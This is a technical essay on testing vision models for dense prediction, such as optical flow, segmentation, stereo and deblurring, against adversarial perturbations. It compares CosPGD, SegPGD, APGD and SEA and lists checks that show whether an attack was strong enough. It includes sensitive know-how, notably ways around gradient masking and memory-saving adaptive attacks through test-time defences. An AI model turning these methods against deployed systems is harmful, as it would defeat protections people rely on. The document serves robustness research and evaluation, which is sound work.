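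Adding the same amount to both components of a flow doesn't change its softmax, so (5, 5) and (0, 0) both give (0.5, 0.5). If the target is zero motion, a prediction of (5, 5) is off by 7.07 pixels, but the weight $1-w$ at that pixel is zero.

| Predicted flow | Distance from the zero target | Weight in a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.09 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0.26 |
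| (30, 0) | 30 | 0.29 |
| (5, 5) | 7.1 | 0 |
| (30, 28) | 41 | 0.20 |
| (30, 30) | 42 | 0 |

Letting the gradient flow through the weight wouldn't help at (5, 5), where the weight is at its minimum and its gradient is also zero. Elsewhere it could push a pixel the wrong way. At (3, 0), with EPE as the loss, the attack would reduce the horizontal motion but also push the vertical motion away from zero, a bit more than a quarter as strongly, because that also makes the two components more alike.

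How much the blind spot matters depends on the scene. When a car drives straight ahead, the static background appears to move away from the point the car is heading toward. The two components of this motion are equal only along one diagonal line through that point, and the weight recovers once they differ by a few pixels. In a video where the camera pans diagonally, almost the whole image could have a weight near zero.

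The weight also depends on the units of the network's output. For a zero target, it is roughly $(u-v)^2/8$ when the difference between $u$ and $v$ is small, and it hardly changes once the difference exceeds about 3. If a network outputs motion as a fraction of the image width instead of in pixels, every difference is small and the weight grows with the square of the motion, so the attack would concentrate on the fastest parts of the scene.

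Untargeted weights behave just as oddly. They are supposed to fall as a prediction gets worse, but they follow the error only loosely.

| True flow | Predicted flow | Error | Weight in an untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 0) | (60, 0) | 30 | 1.00 |
| (30, 0) | (30, 29) | 29 | 0.94 |
| (30, 0) | (30, 31) | 31 | 0.35 |
| (30, 0) | (30, 35) | 35 | 0.01 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 2.8 | 0.27 |

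For fast motion, the weight depends mostly on which component is larger. A prediction can be off by 30 pixels and keep its full weight if the same component is still larger, while a slow-moving pixel can lose most of its weight over an error of less than 3 pixels.

### Steering RAFT toward zero motion

The clearest regression result in CosPGD's favour comes from a targeted attack. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked RAFT on KITTI 2015 under an L∞ budget, with zero motion everywhere as the target. The table gives the mean EPE between the attacked prediction and the target, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

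| Iterations | PGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.7 | 20.6 |
| 40 | 7.3 | 4.8 |

After 40 iterations CosPGD had about a third less distance left to cover. After three, there was no difference worth mentioning.

The weights in the zero-target table may explain both rows. At the start, most pixels in a driving scene are moving by several pixels or more, so nearly all of them have a weight close to 0.29. Equal weights give the same steps as no weights, so CosPGD behaves like PGD. Later, some pixels have reached the target. If the loss is EPE, a pixel 0.1 away from its target still influences PGD's step as strongly as one 30 away, and the direction of that influence changes whenever the pixel overshoots. CosPGD cuts the nearer pixel's influence to less than a two-hundredth of the other's. If that pixel drifts away again, its weight increases again.

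On this account, the benefit comes from shrinking the gradient as a prediction nears its target, not from the cosine itself. A loss that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, such as the Huber loss, would shrink the gradient similarly without the blind spot on the diagonal. Testing that loss in the same attack would show whether the account is right.

PCFA attacks optical flow without any per-pixel weighting and matches CosPGD under an L2 budget, so weighting is evidently not the only way to get close to the target. PCFA also uses a different optimiser, and a better optimiser might provide part of CosPGD's gain over PGD without the weighting.

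### Untargeted flow attacks and the outlier rate

CosPGD largely loses its advantage over PGD in untargeted attacks. The two cause about the same mean EPE on RAFT, and CosPGD's outlier rate is lower. A similar mean with fewer outliers suggests that CosPGD concentrates its damage in fewer pixels, although Agnihotri and colleagues interpret the result as damage spread more widely over the image.

Let $\rho$ be the share of outliers, $a$ their average error and $b$ the average error of the remaining pixels. Then

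$$\text{mean EPE} = \rho\,a + (1-\rho)\,b.$$

The remaining pixels are within the tolerance, so for true motions of up to 60 pixels $b$ is at most 3. Suppose two attacks both cause a mean error of 30 pixels, the first with 90% outliers and the second with 80%, and the remaining pixels are off by 1 pixel on average. The outliers must then have an average error of 33.2 pixels in the first attack and 37.3 in the second, so the second attack concentrates its error on fewer pixels.

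The second attack could not have made up the difference by doing more harm below the tolerance. For its outliers to have an average error of 33.2 pixels as well, its other pixels would have to be off by 17 pixels on average, and they would then be outliers themselves.

Despite its lower outlier rate, CosPGD might have shifted the predictions at more pixels by 1 or 2 pixels. The median error, or the share of pixels with errors above each of several tolerances, would show whether it did. With only a mean and one outlier rate, it is reasonable to conclude that PGD did at least as well as CosPGD, and better if the tester cares about how many pixels become outliers.

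The weights give no strong reason to expect otherwise. For fast motion, they stay near 1 even when errors are large, so CosPGD is nearly the same as PGD. A pixel's weight drops only when the smaller of its two components becomes the larger. The pixel then has almost no influence, even if the attack still needs to hold its prediction in place.

### Models with one output channel

Disparity and depth models usually output one number per pixel. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so every prediction matches its reference after the softmax, and the formula gives $w_i = 1$ at every pixel.

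Untargeted CosPGD then multiplies every loss by 1 and becomes plain PGD. The targeted version multiplies every loss by zero, so its gradient vanishes and the image never moves from its random start. A tester who didn't notice this would conclude that the model is extremely robust to targeted attacks.

Using a sigmoid or raw disparities instead doesn't solve this, because the cosine similarity of any two positive numbers is 1. Adding a second channel fixed at zero helps only for small values, because the softmax of (20, 0) is practically the same as that of (60, 0).

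Agnihotri and colleagues list disparity estimation among the tasks CosPGD covers. Their package documentation explains how to switch from class labels to continuous values, but describes no special treatment for a single channel. Stereo results labelled "CosPGD" therefore need a note on how the code computed the weight. If untargeted CosPGD and PGD give the same score apart from small random differences, the match is expected from the formula and isn't independent evidence that two attacks agree.

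Stereo networks that score a list of candidate disparities offer one way out. The tester can apply the segmentation weight to the candidates' probabilities, at the price of treating a prediction of 41 pixels as completely wrong when the truth is 40. A simpler choice is to base the weight on distance. With $r_i$ as the error at a pixel, the tester could use

$$w_i = e^{-r_i^2/\tau}$$

in an untargeted attack and $1-w_i$ in a targeted one, held fixed at each iteration. This works for any number of channels and has no blind directions. If the loss is absolute error and $\tau = 18$, a pixel has a pull of 0.99 at an error of half a pixel, 0.61 at 3 and 0.14 at 6. Accurate pixels therefore pull hardest, which isn't true of the bounded loss that Chung and colleagues use for depth, where the pull is zero at zero error. But it would no longer be CosPGD, and a paper that used it should say so.

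### Deblurring

Image restoration models output three colour values per pixel, so the weight varies, but only a little. Any shade of grey has three equal values, so its softmax is one third for each. A black prediction for a white pixel therefore gets a weight of 1, the same as a perfect prediction. Only differences in hue lower the weight, and never below about two thirds for colour values between 0 and 1. On this calculation, untargeted CosPGD should do roughly what PGD does.

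Agnihotri and colleagues found no gap between the attacks on Restormer, a transformer for image restoration. On NAFNet, a convolutional restoration network, one attack did more damage before adversarial training and the other did more after it. The scores are PSNRs, so a lower score means more damage.

| Network | PGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|
| NAFNet, 5 iterations | 10.27 dB | 8.67 dB |
| NAFNet, adversarially trained | 15.76 dB | 17.33 dB |

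Each gap is about 1.6 decibels, so the stronger attack caused roughly 45% more mean squared error. Under CosPGD, the ordinary NAFNet's root-mean-square error was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twelve times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows to any input value.

Weights that vary so little may make this much difference because a network under attack can output values far outside the valid range before clipping. The two-thirds limit doesn't apply to those values, so the weight could fall close to zero at some pixels. Another possible reason is that the damage from both attacks is still growing quickly after five iterations, so a small early lead looks like a large gap. Neither would explain why the order reverses on the adversarially trained network. That reversal shows that weighting by correctness does not make an attack on restoration stronger in general.

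The gap is also large enough to change how models rank. NAFNet ranked above the Baseline network, the model from which its designers derived it, under one attack and below it under the other. A tester who ran only one attack would have had no sign that the other reversed the order. Running both and keeping the lower PSNR for each image avoids having to choose between them.

### Why papers rank CosPGD differently

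Papers disagree about whether CosPGD is better than SegPGD on segmentation, where the formula makes the most sense. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked SegFormer, a transformer-based segmentation network, on ADE20K, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes. CosPGD was stronger than PGD and SegPGD at every budget and number of iterations they tried. Croce and colleagues compared the attacks on six models at three budgets each, and CosPGD was weaker than SegPGD in all 18 cases, leaving more pixels correct.

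This is in large part because "CosPGD" refers to two attacks. One normalises the class scores with a softmax and the other with a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a number between 0 and 1. Different datasets can't be the explanation, because half of Croce's cases also use ADE20K. The table shows results for the robust UPerNet on PASCAL VOC, with 300 iterations at 12/255.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
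|---|---|
| CosPGD with softmax | 34.6% |
| SegPGD, as Matyasko and colleagues ran it | 35.9% |
| SegPGD, as Croce and colleagues ran it | 45.3% |
| CosPGD with sigmoid | 47.4% |
| CosPGD, as Croce and colleagues ran it | 56.6% |

CosPGD does slightly better than SegPGD's 35.9% with a softmax but much worse with a sigmoid, so the choice of normalisation is enough to reverse their ranking.

The sigmoid is weaker because it can saturate. Suppose a network with 21 classes gives the correct class a score of 10 and every other class a score of 5. The softmax weight is 1.00, and it drops to 0.007 if an attack swaps the correct class's score with that of a wrong class. The sigmoid weight only drops from 0.220 to 0.218, because the sigmoid of 5 is 0.993 and the sigmoid of 10 is 0.99995, so all 21 entries are close to 1 before and after the swap. When every pixel has nearly the same weight, the attack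 is nearly the same as plain PGD with cross-entropy.

Subtracting 7.5 from every score would not change the network's predictions or its cross-entropy loss, but the sigmoid weights would become 0.94 and 0.08, and the attack would work as intended. The strength of the sigmoid version therefore depends on an arbitrary offset in the network's scores, so it can vary between models for reasons unrelated to robustness.

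Normalisation doesn't explain the whole difference. CosPGD left 56.6% accuracy in Croce's tests, 9.2 points more than the sigmoid version left elsewhere. The rest may come from the optimiser, which also explains the similar 9.4-point gap between the two SegPGD results in the table.

The disagreement also looks larger at bigger budgets. In Croce and colleagues' results for the robust UPerNet, CosPGD trails SegPGD by 0.3 points at 4/255, 3.6 at 8/255 and 11.3 at 12/255. On the ADE20K version, accuracy at 12/255 is 19.5% under CosPGD and 5.5% under SegPGD. Testing only at the training budget of 4/255 would have shown the two attacks to be about equal. The metric matters too, since softmax CosPGD is slightly stronger than SegPGD when measured by accuracy but slightly weaker when measured by mIoU.

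The softmax version's 34.6% is about what we would expect from its weighting. For two classes, its gradient at each pixel matches that of the Tsallis loss with $q = 0$, up to a factor between 1 and 1.41. Matyasko and colleagues ran that loss on the same network with the same budget and number of iterations, and accuracy fell to 34.2%. Their full TsallisPGD attack, which changes which pixels it focuses on as it runs, lowered accuracy to 30.7%, so even the better version of CosPGD would overstate this model's accuracy under attack by about four points.

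## Checking that the attack was strong enough

A successful attack is easy to verify. The tester can confirm that the perturbation is within the budget, run the model on the perturbed image and see the wrong output. If an attack fails, a better one might still find a harmful perturbation within the budget.

A model's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and its error under attack is only a lower bound on its worst-case error. A model that keeps 30% mIoU under attack could therefore be less robust than one that keeps 20%, because the attack may have come close to the worst case only on the second model.

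Optical flow researchers had this problem in 2022, when only two attacks on flow networks existed. According to *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, one didn't effectively limit the perturbation, and the other was weak because it was designed to work in the physical world. The paper therefore measures an attack's strength separately from the model's robustness. An attack is stronger if it brings the output closer to the target.

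### Why attacks fail on classifiers

One cause is a fixed step size. If each step is two grey levels, an input value whose best offset is three levels may keep jumping past it, and extra iterations will not help. The best step size also varies with the model and the budget, so one copied from another paper may not suit the model or budget being tested.

A second cause is cross-entropy on a very confident model. Suppose the correct class has a score of 12 and the best wrong class has a score of 7. The wrong class has a probability of about 0.007, which gives a usable gradient. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the predicted labels stay the same but the gap grows from 5 to 500. The wrong class's probability is now about $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point.

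In a dense model, the total gradient rarely vanishes like this, because some pixels are usually uncertain. Matyasko and colleagues note that the attack instead struggles to change the pixels that the model predicts correctly and with confidence.

The third cause is gradient masking, where harmful perturbations exist but following the gradient doesn't find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

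A defence can deprive an attack of useful gradients in several ways. It may include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding every colour to one of 16 levels. It may randomise its computation, so that each gradient points in a different direction. Or it may run such a long computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. An attacker can get around rounding by treating it during backpropagation as if it left the input unchanged, and around randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

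Masking can also arise by accident. Gu and colleagues give it as one reason why classifiers trained on one-step attacks resist only one-step attacks. Croce and colleagues are suspicious of segmentation defences that clean the image before passing it to an ordinary network. These defences were tested only with limited attacks, and stronger evaluations had already broken similar defences for classifiers.

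### APGD, the DLR loss and AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein addressed these failures in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). Their version of PGD, called APGD, starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and reduces it when progress stalls. Each move also includes part of the previous one, which damps sudden changes of direction.

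APGD decides whether to shorten the step at fixed checkpoints. In a 100-iteration attack, these begin at iterations 22, 41, 57 and 70 and then come closer together. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step if either of these is true:

- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint.
- The best loss so far hasn't improved since the last checkpoint, and APGD didn't halve the step there.

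After halving the step, the attack continues from the best perturbation it has found so far. At a budget of 8/255, the steps shrink from 16 grey levels to 8, then 4, and so on. The early steps explore the allowed set, and the later ones settle on values between its edges.

For the confident-model problem, Croce and Hein replace cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. Let $u_y$ be the correct class's score, and $u_{(1)}$ and $u_{(3)}$ the largest and third-largest scores. Then

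$$\ell_{\text{DLR}} = -\,\frac{u_y - \max_{k \neq y} u_k}{u_{(1)} - u_{(3)}}.$$

If the scores are 12, 7 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss is still −0.5 and the direction of its gradient is unchanged. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss either.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. The standard version consists of

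1. APGD with cross-entropy,
2. APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, run once for each of several wrong classes,
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and
4. Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients.

The tester has no step size to tune, which removes an easy way to run a weak attack by mistake.

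### What carries over to dense prediction

| Component | Segmentation | Flow, depth and restoration |
|---|---|---|
| APGD's step rule | Works | Works |
| Cross-entropy | Works, but overweights wrong pixels | Needs a model that predicts over bins |
| DLR loss | Needs three classes and a mask | Needs class scores |
| Smallest-perturbation search | Needs a required share of wrong pixels | Needs an error tolerance |
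| Random search | Possible, but has no standard version | Possible, but has no standard version |

Croce and colleagues note that APGD works with general objectives and constraint sets, so it can maximise end-point error (EPE) as easily as cross-entropy. However, it needs a loss that tracks the attack's progress. Masked cross-entropy can fall when an attack flips a pixel, because the pixel then leaves the sum, and APGD could treat this as a stall. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when computing the gradient. CosPGD's changing weights could cause the same problem, so monitoring the unweighted loss or the damage score is safer.

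Using a better step rule doesn't make up for a poor loss. Agnihotri and colleagues ran APGD with cross-entropy loss on DeepLabV3 at 8/255. After three iterations, it was weaker than ordinary PGD, leaving 13.7% mIoU compared with 10.7%. After 100 iterations, it was stronger, leaving 5.1% compared with 7.0%. SegPGD, which uses a fixed step but a better loss, left 2.2%.

The DLR loss removes the effect of the scores' scale, but pixels still compete for influence over the perturbation. If the correct class ranks below third, the gradient with respect to its score stays the same size however far that score falls. A badly misclassified pixel therefore continues to influence the perturbation, much as it does under cross-entropy. The loss is also undefined for a two-class model, such as one that separates road from everything else, because there is no third score.

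Searching for the smallest harmful perturbation is awkward for a dense model because the tester must first define success. ALMA prox, a segmentation attack that searches this way, tries to misclassify 99% of the pixels. After 500 iterations against a robust UPerNet, it had failed to do this within a perturbation of 32/255 for 77% of the images. APGD with masked cross-entropy succeeded on every image in 300 iterations.

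### The DDC-AT case

Xu, Zhao and Jia designed DDC-AT (dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training) in 2021 to make segmentation networks robust. It uses extra network branches during training. Their PSPNet has about 76% mIoU on clean PASCAL VOC images. The table shows later researchers' results from attacking it at 8/255. BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without a random start.

| Attack | Iterations | mIoU left |
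|---|---|---|
| BIM, run by Agnihotri and colleagues | 2 | 74.0% |
| BIM, run by Agnihotri and colleagues | 4 | 51.6% |
| BIM, run by Agnihotri and colleagues | 10 | 26.9% |
| PGD, run by Gu and colleagues | 10 | 28.5% |
| PGD, run by Gu and colleagues | 20 | 19.0% |
| PGD, run by Gu and colleagues | 40 | 14.3% |
| PGD, run by Gu and colleagues | 100 | 10.5% |
| SegPGD, run by Croce and colleagues | 300 | 1.3% |
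| SEA, run by Croce and colleagues | 3 × 300 | 0.0% |

Pixel accuracy under SEA, the ensemble of three segmentation losses, was also 0.0%. So a network that seemed to keep about a third of its performance after ten iterations had no robustness at this budget. The two-iteration result is nearly meaningless, because two steps of 0.01 from the clean image can change each pixel value by at most 0.02, and the budget is 0.031.

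The short attacks also produced the wrong ranking. After 10 and 20 iterations, DDC-AT did better than a PSPNet that Gu and colleagues had trained with ordinary 3-step PGD. After 40 it did worse, and after 100 it had 10.5% mIoU, compared with 13.9% for the PSPNet. Under DeepFool, an attack designed for classifiers, DDC-AT kept 67.8%, so it would have looked almost unaffected by the attack.

Agnihotri and colleagues found that the original attack code also had a bug. It normalised images as if their values ran from 0 to 1, when they ran from 0 to 255. They concluded that the published results under attack were wrong, corrected the code and reran the experiments, which gave the BIM results in the table. They had reproduced the published *clean* scores before the correction, so checking those would not have exposed the bug.

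### Two undefended networks change places

Agnihotri and colleagues also compared PSPNet with DeepLabV3, both trained normally, on PASCAL VOC at 8/255. The table shows each model's mIoU under two attacks.

| Iterations | SegPGD: PSPNet | SegPGD: DeepLabV3 | CosPGD: PSPNet | CosPGD: DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.19% | 6.76% | 7.03% | 4.44% |
| 5 | 4.70% | 4.86% | 2.15% | 1.84% |
| 10 | 2.72% | 3.84% | 0.41% | 0.69% |
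| 100 | 0.83% | 2.15% | 0.0002% | 0.005% |

PSPNet looks more robust than DeepLabV3 after three SegPGD iterations, but less robust after five or more. The ranking also reverses between three and five iterations with plain PGD.

The paper presents this as an advantage of CosPGD, which it says identifies DeepLabV3 as the more robust network even after a few iterations, but its results don't support that. After three iterations, PSPNet also looks more robust under CosPGD, by about the same margin as under SegPGD, and it still does after five when measured by mIoU. The ranking under CosPGD changes only by the tenth iteration.

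It isn't clear that either ranking means much. CosPGD eventually destroys both networks' predictions, so the rankings mostly show how quickly an attack works on each. A tester choosing between the two networks should find a smaller budget at which at least one still works.

### More steps

The first check is to keep doubling the number of iterations until the score stops changing. If the score is still falling, the attack hasn't finished. Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, using 3-step PGD. Its mIoU fell from 28.8% after 10 attack iterations to 17.3% after 20, 9.3% after 40 and 4.0% after 100.

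Each iteration count tested needs its own run from the start, because SegPGD and TsallisPGD change their losses according to the fraction of the attack completed, and APGD places its checkpoints the same way. The tenth iteration of a 100-iteration attack is therefore not equivalent to a complete 10-iteration attack.

A flat curve is necessary but not sufficient to show that an attack was strong enough. Plain PGD levelled off at about 7% mIoU on DeepLabV3, although other losses push the score almost to zero. The gap was larger in an L2 test of the undefended DeepLabV3, which scores 76.2% on clean images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which balances perturbation size against attack loss, left 72.4% mIoU after three iterations and 71.8% after 100, while CosPGD left 11.0% at a budget of 128/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack had converged, but probably on perturbations too small to change many predictions.

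Agnihotri and colleagues regard 40 or more iterations as a very high number for a white-box attack, and value CosPGD partly because it needs fewer. That is a good reason to use it in training or for a quick comparison. For a final evaluation, the extra time for more iterations is usually acceptable. Their timings for RAFT imply about 0.85 minutes per PGD iteration over a KITTI validation set on one graphics processor, so 300 iterations would take a little over four hours. On both versions of Sintel, the same attack would take almost three days, so a tester might use a subset of the images.

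### More restarts

The next check is to add restarts and keep the worst result for each image. If the results vary widely between restarts, some runs are getting stuck, and the worst of a few may be far from the true worst case.

Similar results from every run are weaker evidence that the attack was strong enough. Croce and colleagues ran their attacks on the robust UPerNet with three random seeds, and the standard deviation of every score was at most 0.4 points. Yet at 12/255, accuracy under attack ranged from 31.5% to 38.6% depending on the loss, so an attack can give nearly the same score on every run and still leave accuracy about 7 points higher than an attack with a different loss. Restarts test whether the result depends on the starting position, but they all use the same loss and so share its flaws.

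### Larger budgets

The third check is to raise the budget until the output collapses. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the worst-case score cannot improve as the budget grows. If the measured accuracy rises with the budget, the attack at the larger budget has failed to find the worst case.

As the perturbation budget increases, accuracy should eventually fall close to zero. A curve that flattens well above zero suggests masked gradients or a poor loss. Croce and colleagues used this test on their own models. Their attacks sometimes got stuck at the intended budget, but robust accuracy still fell to zero at larger budgets, so they concluded that the gradients were valid and the optimisation needed improving.

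The segmentation results in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* are an example of failure. The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes with and without the paper's feature-averaging defence.

| Attack | Budget | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 2/255 | 18.4% | 32.8% |
| CosPGD | 4/255 | 17.2% | 27.4% |
| CosPGD | 8/255 | 15.4% | 22.4% |
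| SegPGD | 2/255 | 1.0% | 23.5% |
| SegPGD | 4/255 | 0.5% | 9.1% |
| SegPGD | 8/255 | 0.4% | 2.3% |

Quadrupling the budget lowers the undefended network's score under CosPGD by a suspiciously small three points. SegPGD reduces the score almost to zero even at 2/255, so CosPGD was much too weak here, possibly because of its normalisation or another implementation detail. At 8/255, the defence seems to preserve 22.4% mIoU under CosPGD, but it preserves only 2.3% under SegPGD.

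For regression, the equivalent of collapse depends on the attack. A targeted attack should bring the output to the target, while an untargeted attack should raise the error until the output reaches the limit of the model's range. The error curve flattens there because the error can't grow any further, not because the attack is weak.

### Several losses

The fourth check is to repeat the attack with losses that weight the pixels differently. If one loss produces a much stronger attack than another, the weaker result was misleading, and a third loss might do better still. For segmentation, the set should include one loss that favours correct pixels and one that keeps some weight on wrong ones. For regression, it could include EPE, a bounded loss set to the tester's tolerance, and targeted attacks in more than one direction. For restoration, testers should run both PGD and CosPGD, because NAFNet's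 ranking depends on which one is used.

It helps to record how much each added loss lowers accuracy. On the robust UPerNet at 12/255, Croce and colleagues reduced accuracy to 31.5% with their best single loss, 29.4% with the best pair and 28.1% with all three. The shrinking gains are mildly reassuring, but a fourth loss might still have lowered accuracy by another point.

### Attacks without gradients

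The fifth check is to try an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients. The simplest version is random noise of the same norm. If noise does as much damage as PGD, the gradients are useless or the code is broken.

A transfer attack provides a more demanding check. The tester makes perturbations on another network and applies them to the target. An attack with full access to the target should lower accuracy much more than the transferred perturbations do, and it did for Croce and colleagues' robust Segmenter on ADE20K.

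| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred from an undefended Segmenter | 68.8% | 68.6% | 68.3% |
| Transferred from another robust Segmenter | 66.3% | 63.1% | 57.4% |
| SEA on the model itself | 55.3% | 33.3% | 8.9% |

Perturbations generated on the undefended network hardly affect the robust one, so a tester who used only those would learn very little about the robust network's resistance to attack.

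Agnihotri and colleagues report a case where this check fails, although they don't discuss it in those terms. With 20 iterations at 8/255, PGD run directly on DeepLabV3 reduced its mIoU to 6.8%, but PGD perturbations made on PSPNet reduced it to 5.1%. For SegPGD, the direct attack left 3.3% and the transferred one 1.9%. An attack made without access to the model shouldn't do better than one made with access. CosPGD run directly on DeepLabV3 left only 0.1%, so the gradients were good and masking doesn't explain the result. Direct PGD and SegPGD did worse because their losses made poor use of those gradients.

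Random search is the strongest version of this check, because it works even when the gradient is zero. It also doesn't need a differentiable loss, so it could directly maximise the number of wrong labels or the KITTI outlier rate. But it takes a lot of computation, because each small change to the image needs another run of the model. Croce and colleagues consider an efficient black-box attack on segmentation an open research problem and did not include one in SEA. They warn that SEA can therefore overestimate the robustness of defences that mask gradients, though they rarely see masking in adversarially trained models.

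If a defence adds steps around the network, the white-box attack must also go through those steps. *Test-Time Defense* includes an adaptive attack of this kind for classification. This attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.2% to 52.4% under 100 PGD iterations, compared with 46.4% for the same network without the defence. The main results for dense tasks don't include an adaptive attack, so they are weaker evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

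The paper argues that adaptive attacks are impractical because memory use rises from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes for one image when the defence uses 49 shifted copies. A tester can avoid most of this increase because the defence averages the copies' features. The attack can first compute the average without storing intermediate results, then backpropagate through one copy at a time and add up the gradients. This takes longer but needs little more memory than attacking a single copy.

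### A map of the damage

The sixth check is to plot the error at every pixel. A high average error can hide a large region that the attack did not affect, such as the correctly labelled block that PGD left in DeepLabV3's predictions. On a flow map, the plot may show a small bright patch of very large errors surrounded by nearly unchanged motion, and whether that counts as a failure depends on the damage score.

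Error maps for different attacks need a common colour scale. Agnihotri and colleagues compare PGD and CosPGD on RAFT by plotting the change in EPE at each pixel, divided by the largest error in the attacked prediction. Suppose one attack's largest error is 200 pixels of motion and another's is 40. A change of 10 then appears at 5% brightness on the first map and 25% on the second, so the second attack looks more widespread even where both do the same damage. Plotting raw errors with a fixed maximum avoids this, and a contour at the error tolerance shows which pixels count as outliers.

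### Input scaling

The last check takes almost no time and could come first. The tester subtracts the clean image from the final perturbed one and converts the largest difference to grey levels. With a budget of 8/255, the difference should be 8 or very slightly less. If the code applies a budget of 0.031 to values that run from 0 to 255, the difference will be only 0.03, and almost any model will look robust.

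Running the attack code with a budget of zero is also useful, because the score should match the clean score from the normal evaluation code. If it is much lower, the attack is probably feeding the network badly scaled images and computing gradients for inputs the model would never receive in normal use. Saving the perturbed image, reloading it and passing it through the normal pipeline checks for both problems at once, although rounding will remove perturbations smaller than half a grey level.

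### Certified bounds

None of these checks can prove that an attack found the worst case. A certificate proves that no perturbation within a given budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. The true worst case for that budget lies between the damage from the best attack and the certified limit.

The most scalable method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for classifiers in 2019. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. For segmentation, the vote happens separately at each pixel. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class has a probability of at least $p > 0.5$ under that noise, the label can't change for any perturbation with an L2 norm below

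$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is 0.58. Spread evenly over a 473 by 473 colour image, that is a change of about 0.2 grey levels per value, far below the 8/255 budget of most attacks.

The guarantee covers the smoothed model, not the original one. It holds only with a chosen statistical confidence, because the tester estimates $p$ from samples. With hundreds of thousands of pixels, some estimates will be wrong by chance unless the tester corrects for the number of pixels. Certifying each pixel separately is pessimistic, because it lets the attacker use a different perturbation against each one.

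For regression, the model can return the median of the noisy predictions instead of a vote. A perturbation of norm $\varepsilon$ can then move the median only as far as the $\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$ quantiles of the predictions around the clean image. If $\varepsilon = \sigma$, these are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. The guarantee is useful if the noisy depth predictions at a pixel are mostly between 9 and 11 metres, but not if they range from 5 to 50 metres.

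Smoothing can also help as a defence without giving a guarantee at the tested budget. *Test-Time Defense* used it as a baseline for the stereo network PSMNet. Under PGD at 1.3 grey levels, smoothing cut the mean error from 64.0 pixels to 11.1, but at 5.1 grey levels it only cut it from 161.7 to 149.0. These errors were measured under particular attacks, and a stronger attack could raise them.

Another kind of certificate uses a network's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input, both measured in the L2 norm. If the perturbation's norm is at most $\varepsilon$, the prediction can change by more than $\tau$ at no more than $(L\varepsilon/\tau)^2$ pixels. The zero-motion attack on RAFT implies that $L$ is at least about 2,300 on KITTI. With that value, the certificate can guarantee that the prediction changes by more than 3 at fewer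 than 1% of pixels only if the perturbation's norm is at most 0.09, and the attack's perturbation had a norm of about 8.4. A useful certificate of this kind therefore needs a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant.

### Do current benchmarks pass?

The largest dense-prediction benchmarks are designed for breadth. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 76 segmentation models on four datasets and 61 object detectors on two, with 6,139 evaluations under attacks and image corruptions, or about 45 per model. *FlowBench* takes a similar approach to optical flow. These benchmarks are good for finding patterns across architectures, but running every check on every model would take a great deal of computation. SEA alone needs 900 iterations per image at each budget.

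*DispBench*, the stereo benchmark by Agnihotri and colleagues, offers FGSM, BIM, PGD and CosPGD under several norms. Users set the attack's parameters, so a score labelled "*DispBench*, PGD" is incomplete without the step count. The four attacks are also closely related. FGSM, BIM and PGD can all use the same loss and differ only in their starting points and number of steps. With one output channel, untargeted CosPGD as published is the same as PGD. All four could therefore agree because they miss the same weaknesses. They also all use gradients, so they can't satisfy the fifth check.

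Segmentation has better tools. Both SEA and the comparison by Matyasko and colleagues use 300 iterations per loss. The SEA paper also checks longer runs, restarts, several losses, larger budgets and transfer attacks. The main gap is the lack of a strong gradient-free attack. Flow, stereo and depth have no equally thorough standard suite.

A short attack in a benchmark can still show that a model is fragile. If 10 or 20 iterations are enough to ruin its predictions, a longer attack won't change that conclusion. The results are more doubtful when a model seems robust, or when models near the bottom of the table differ only slightly. Those results need the longer checks before anyone calls one architecture more robust than another.

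### What to report

Missing details have already caused confusion. Croce and colleagues had no code for SegPGD or CosPGD, so they rebuilt both from the papers and correspondence with CosPGD's designers, and their version of CosPGD used the weaker sigmoid normalisation. They also couldn't run SEA on the networks that Gu and colleagues had trained with SegPGD, because the weights weren't public. The best published figure for one of those networks, 17.0% mIoU, comes from 100 iterations of an attack that later attacks have surpassed.

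A reader needs the following to judge or repeat an evaluation:

- **Model and data:** the exact weights, the images used, their size, and any resizing or normalisation.
- **Budget:** the norm and $\varepsilon$ in grey levels, where in the pipeline the limit applies, which frames the attacker can change, and the largest perturbation measured afterwards.
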